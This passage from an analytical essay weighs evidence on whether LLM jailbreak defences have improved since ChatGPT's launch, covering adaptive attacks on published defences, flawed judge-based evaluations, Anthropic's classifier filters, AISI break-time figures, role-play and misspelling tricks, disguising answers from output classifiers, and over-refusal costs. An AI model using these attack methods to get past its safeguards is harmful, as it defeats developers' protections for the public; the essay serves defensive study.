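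Leike and Carlini could both be right, because a safeguard can become much harder to break without becoming unbreakable. A fair test of the pessimistic forecast therefore has to measure both whether attackers still succeed and how much effort they need.

### How published defences have fared

The record for chat-model defences looks much like the one for image defences. In October 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Tramèr and colleagues had similar results against thirteen image defences five years earlier.

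Rando and colleagues divide the defences for language models into four groups. The first trains the model on attacks that have already worked, as OpenAI did. The second disturbs the model's internal activations during training, in the hope of covering attacks nobody has written yet. The third adds a separate classifier to detect harmful text, and the fourth randomly changes the user's message before the model reads it. None of these methods comes with a guarantee that anyone can analyse mathematically.

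Training a model on known attacks can leave it vulnerable to slight variations of them. Shen and colleagues found that misspelling some of the words in a jailbreak could make it work again on GPT-3.5 after the model had learned to refuse it. To do better, a developer needs to train on attacks that are stronger and more varied than the public ones.

The difficulty Hilton identified has turned out to be serious. For image classifiers, a program that follows the gradient finds stronger attacks than any person could, so a developer can generate them automatically and train on them. According to Rando and colleagues, people are still better than programs at attacking chat models. Many successful attacks use a persona, a long conversation or a persuasive pretext, and no one has found a good way to search for these using gradients.

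### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues warned in their 2025 paper that another decade of research might produce little progress. They argue that the problems are now less clearly defined than they were for images, and harder to solve and evaluate. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many of the image defences.

People disagree about which answers are harmful, whereas an image classifier that labels a cat "guacamole" has plainly made an error. Even someone who reads bomb-making instructions may not know whether they would work. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. If a user types an offensive sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces forbidden text, but nobody learns anything about its weaknesses.

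The problem is harder to solve partly because there is no formula for harm. Researchers have to give an attacking program a substitute goal, and the program has to search through an almost unlimited number of possible texts. Mathematical guarantees are also out of reach, because they depend on a perturbation bound, which jailbreaks don't have.

Evaluation may be the most damaging problem, since it affects what anyone can know about the other two. Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, which makes attacks look stronger than they are. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model, which makes the attack look weaker than it is. And if a developer used the judge as the defence,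 blocking every answer it flags as harmful, the defence would get a perfect score no matter how many harmful answers the judge missed.

Companies change commercial models without announcement and often patch published attacks quickly. This protects users, but an outside researcher who repeats an old attack and finds that it succeeds less often cannot tell whether the model has become more robust or has only learned to recognise that attack.

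Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones. But they argue that developers have made progress on typical attacks and hardly any on the worst case, and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack. The distinction between typical and worst-case attacks is sound, but it makes their conclusion narrower than it may first appear. A company whose model withstands typical attacks has protected itself against most of the people who copied DAN from Reddit, even if an expert can still break the model.

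A later version of the paper, for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, replaced the cautious title with *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The abstract hardly changed, except that "may fail" became "may be failing" in its warning about another decade of work. The new title is stronger than the argument supports, because if progress is very hard to measure, it is also hard to show that there has been none.

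### Proposals for better tests

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached a similar diagnosis independently and concentrated on remedies. They start from a general definition of what a robustness test should measure. For a model f and an input x, the worst-case change in the output is

R(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), where the maximum covers every permitted version x′ of the input.

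Here d is a measure of how different two outputs are. Calculating R exactly is usually infeasible in practice, so researchers try to find lower and upper bounds for it. A successful attack proves that R is at least as large as the change it caused, and a mathematical proof of robustness gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, researchers know roughly how robust the model is.

No part of this works for chat models. The permitted inputs include all possible text, there is no agreed d for comparing two pieces of writing, and the methods for proving an upper limit do not scale to models of this size. Researchers can therefore only test the models with attacks, and weak attacks provide little information about the worst case.

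Image researchers could also check their tests by removing the perturbation bound and running the attack again. An attacker who may replace the whole picture should always succeed, so if the attack still failed, something was wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not carry over to chat models, because the attacker can already type anything and automated attacks still fail without considerable manual effort.

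Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to split the problem into parts small enough to measure. One benchmark they criticise includes copyright violations in its overall score. Some developers never trained their models to avoid copying text, so a low score may reflect a design choice rather than a broken safeguard. They propose testing each type of harm separately, using open models that do not change between experiments, and keeping shared leaderboards with standard attacks. They also promised to revisit their arguments after a year or more to see how well those arguments had held up.

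These suggestions are sensible, but they carry a risk the field has faced before. Small changes to pixels were also a simple, measurable problem, and researchers spent years on them while real attackers did other things. Schwinn and colleagues partly allow for this by presenting the narrow tests as an addition to broader ones. Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper state whether it studies a real security problem or a simplified scientific one, which would at least stop readers from confusing the two.

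### Filters around the model

The best evidence against the forecast that patches would fail comes from companies whose defenses no longer rely on the chat model itself to resist jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such defense, which the company tested over thousands of hours of red teaming.

The system begins with a "constitution", a written description of the kinds of content Anthropic wants to block or allow. Anthropic uses it to generate many artificial examples and trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the chat model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

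An output classifier is a strong defence against many jailbreaks because it checks the chat model's answer, however the user got the model to comply. A role-play prompt may get the model to explain something dangerous as a character in a story, but the explanation still has to appear in the story. The paper reports that the classifier also stops many attacks that use computer-generated strings, like those of Zou and colleagues, or that fill a very long message with examples of bad answers. An attacker now has to get the model to answer and also disguise the answer from the output classifier. The input classifier is partly meant to catch such attempts.

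A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) changed the design in response to such disguises. An answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful as a reply to a particular question, so the new system evaluates the answer together with the conversation before it. It also uses probes, small classifiers that take the chat model's internal activations as input. Probes could help because, as the study by Chowdhury and colleagues suggests, a role-playing model's activations may still indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it.

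The revisions also reduced the compute needed by running a full check only on conversations that a quicker classifier has flagged. Suppose the quick check uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the full check uses 50, and the quick check flags 2% of conversations. The two-stage system then uses an average of 1 + 0.02 × 50, or 2 units per conversation, compared with 50 for running the full check on everything. An attack that the quick check misses never reaches the full check, so the company has to set the quick check to flag too much. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's description of a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier first checks whether the content is related to biology.

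Needless refusals are also a problem, and because attacks are rare, they can easily outnumber the attacks. If a chatbot handles ten million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are serious attempts to get dangerous information, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the innocent conversations would interrupt almost 100,000 of them, or about a hundred for every attack. Even at 0.1%, it would interrupt about ten for every attack. A filter that performs well in a laboratory may therefore be useless in a product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system keeps false alarms and computation low enough for a commercial service.

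Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the history of image defences is a good reason to discount what developers report about their own work. But thousands of hours of attacks by people are much better evidence than most of the image defences had. Both papers also limit their claims to universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on most forbidden requests, and neither claims to stop every harmful answer. The later paper lists remaining work, including training the chat model itself to resist disguises.

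### From minutes to hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement.

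This is a far bigger gain than in the 2022 study of violent stories, where adversarial training only doubled the time contractors needed. The two studies measured different things, but they suggest that developers have found a better method than those available when ChatGPT launched.

The same announcement also supports the pessimists, because every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. AISI summarises that part of the report by saying that safeguards "are improving, but remain vulnerable to jailbreaks".

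An industry average would also hide large differences between companies and between types of request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that his team needed about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and about five hours to break others. The large gains came from companies that had invested in protecting against a particular set of dangerous requests. For other requests to the same models, his team still needed only about ten minutes.

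Davies used this to explain a familiar pattern in which a company publishes a safety report that makes its new model look very robust, and people on Twitter quickly post toxic answers from it. The report and the posts can both be accurate, because the company has focused on blocking requests about something like weapons, while the users are asking for insults. Much of what people got from ChatGPT in its first weeks was the less protected kind of content.

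A defense that takes an expert several hours to break also gives less protection when many people are trying. If an expert needs seven hours on average and is equally likely to succeed in any minute, a hundred experts working separately would produce the first jailbreak after about four minutes on average. Real searches involve steps that take time, so the true figure would be longer, and there may not be a hundred people with the skill and the motive. But once one person succeeds and publishes the result, everyone else can copy it, at least until the company notices.

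The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model is therefore a poor measure of how safe the model is from the public as a whole. It better measures how safe the model is from someone working alone, who has to find a method no one has published. That person may matter most for the most dangerous requests, since somebody who wants help with a weapon has good reasons not to discuss it on a forum.

### Role-play since 2023

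The AISI figures cover jailbreaks of any kind, so they do not show whether role-play alone would still be enough. Open models are easier to study, and role-play still worked very well on the four that Chowdhury and colleagues tested in 2026.

Commercial models are probably harder to break with role-play, because developers have known about it for years and can train against it, as Anthropic seems to have done with Claude v1.3. Commercial models may also have filters around them. Where no filter covers the request, a good role-play prompt could still succeed, and the ten-minute figure from Davies suggests that something fairly simple often does. The first week's method has therefore lost most of its effectiveness where companies have tried hardest to stop it, and perhaps much less elsewhere.

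### Requests that help both sides

Some forbidden requests are hard for even a good filter to block, because honest users need the same answers. In June 2026 people argued about whether a reported way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models was a jailbreak. Willison published a passage arguing that it was not, because the prompts had asked for defensive work. According to the passage, security staff need a model that can fix the bugs in a file, explain why each fix matters and write tests to confirm it, and removing that ability would make the model worse at defensive work.

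Unlike in the role-play cases, where the user's pretext is the trick, the stated purpose here may be genuine, but a criminal could send the same words. No improvement in recognising jailbreaks would distinguish an honest user from a criminal, although a company could check who its users are or watch what they do over a longer period.

The stakes in such disputes are also rising, because models' cyber abilities are more useful to both defenders and successful jailbreakers than they were in 2022. According to AISI, models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later, and in 2025 it tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

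### How far the forecast has held

The pessimistic forecast has held in the sense that attackers have kept succeeding and no single patch has ended the problem. Three years after the launch, AISI could still break every system it tested, and most of the published defences that researchers attacked in October 2025 failed badly.

The forecast has not held if it meant that defenders would gain almost nothing for their effort. By late 2025, experts needed hours instead of minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models. Chatbot defenders seem to have made more progress in less time than image researchers did, although the measures are too different for an exact comparison.

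The evidence only partly supports the view that the forecast was right about safety training and wrong about filters outside the model. Filters probably account for much of the improvement, but they are neural networks too, and attackers have found ways past them. The probes in Anthropic's later system also make the boundary between the model and its filters less clear, since they use signals from inside the chat model. Combining several imperfect defences with a narrow list of subjects to protect has probably helped most. An attacker has to defeat all the defences with one message, and the developer can check a few subjects much more carefully than everything a chatbot might discuss.

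Rando and colleagues worry about this solution because systems with many hidden parts are difficult for outsiders to test, and some of their apparent strength may come from secrecy. In other areas of security, preventing independent analysis has led to serious breaches. The AISI tests reduce this concern somewhat, because a government team with time and expertise carried out the attacks, but most researchers cannot repeat those tests.

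Hilton's prediction is harder to score. At the most careful companies, jailbreaking a model on a short list of dangerous requests takes an expert several hours, which may well count as robust "for practical purposes". Models are not robust on insults, offensive jokes and most other things that ChatGPT was supposed to refuse in 2022, which take ten minutes to elicit. It is also unclear whether preventing jailbreaks has been easier than stopping models from making things up, because there is no obvious way to compare hours of attack with the frequency of false answers. Hilton also cautioned that if companies mostly fixed jailbreaking, people should not conclude that aligning much smarter models would be as easy, and that caution has held up well.

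### What acting on it would have changed in 2022

OpenAI would probably still have launched ChatGPT if it had fully believed the pessimistic forecast. The first Constitutional Classifiers paper appeared 26 months after the launch, and even the systems that followed it could be broken. A company waiting for an unbreakable defence would still have been waiting at the end of 2025. If Christiano was right that the model's answers added little to what a search engine offered, the delay would have prevented little harm.

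The forecast could have changed how OpenAI prepared. Separate filters already existed: Facebook's researchers had trained one on attacks in 2020, and OpenAI had its own Moderation API. A company that expected its safety training to fail could have chosen a few subjects where failure would matter most, such as explosives, and filtered the model's output to block answers about them.

A filter might have kept the more dangerous instructions out of the screenshots, but the first week would still have embarrassed OpenAI, because users would still have got offensive poems and lists of petty crimes. The filters of 2022 were also weaker than Anthropic's later ones, and a strict one would have blocked many innocent questions from chemistry students and crime novelists. OpenAI would have had to decide how many of those refusals its users would tolerate, and it could have started measuring that before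 the launch.
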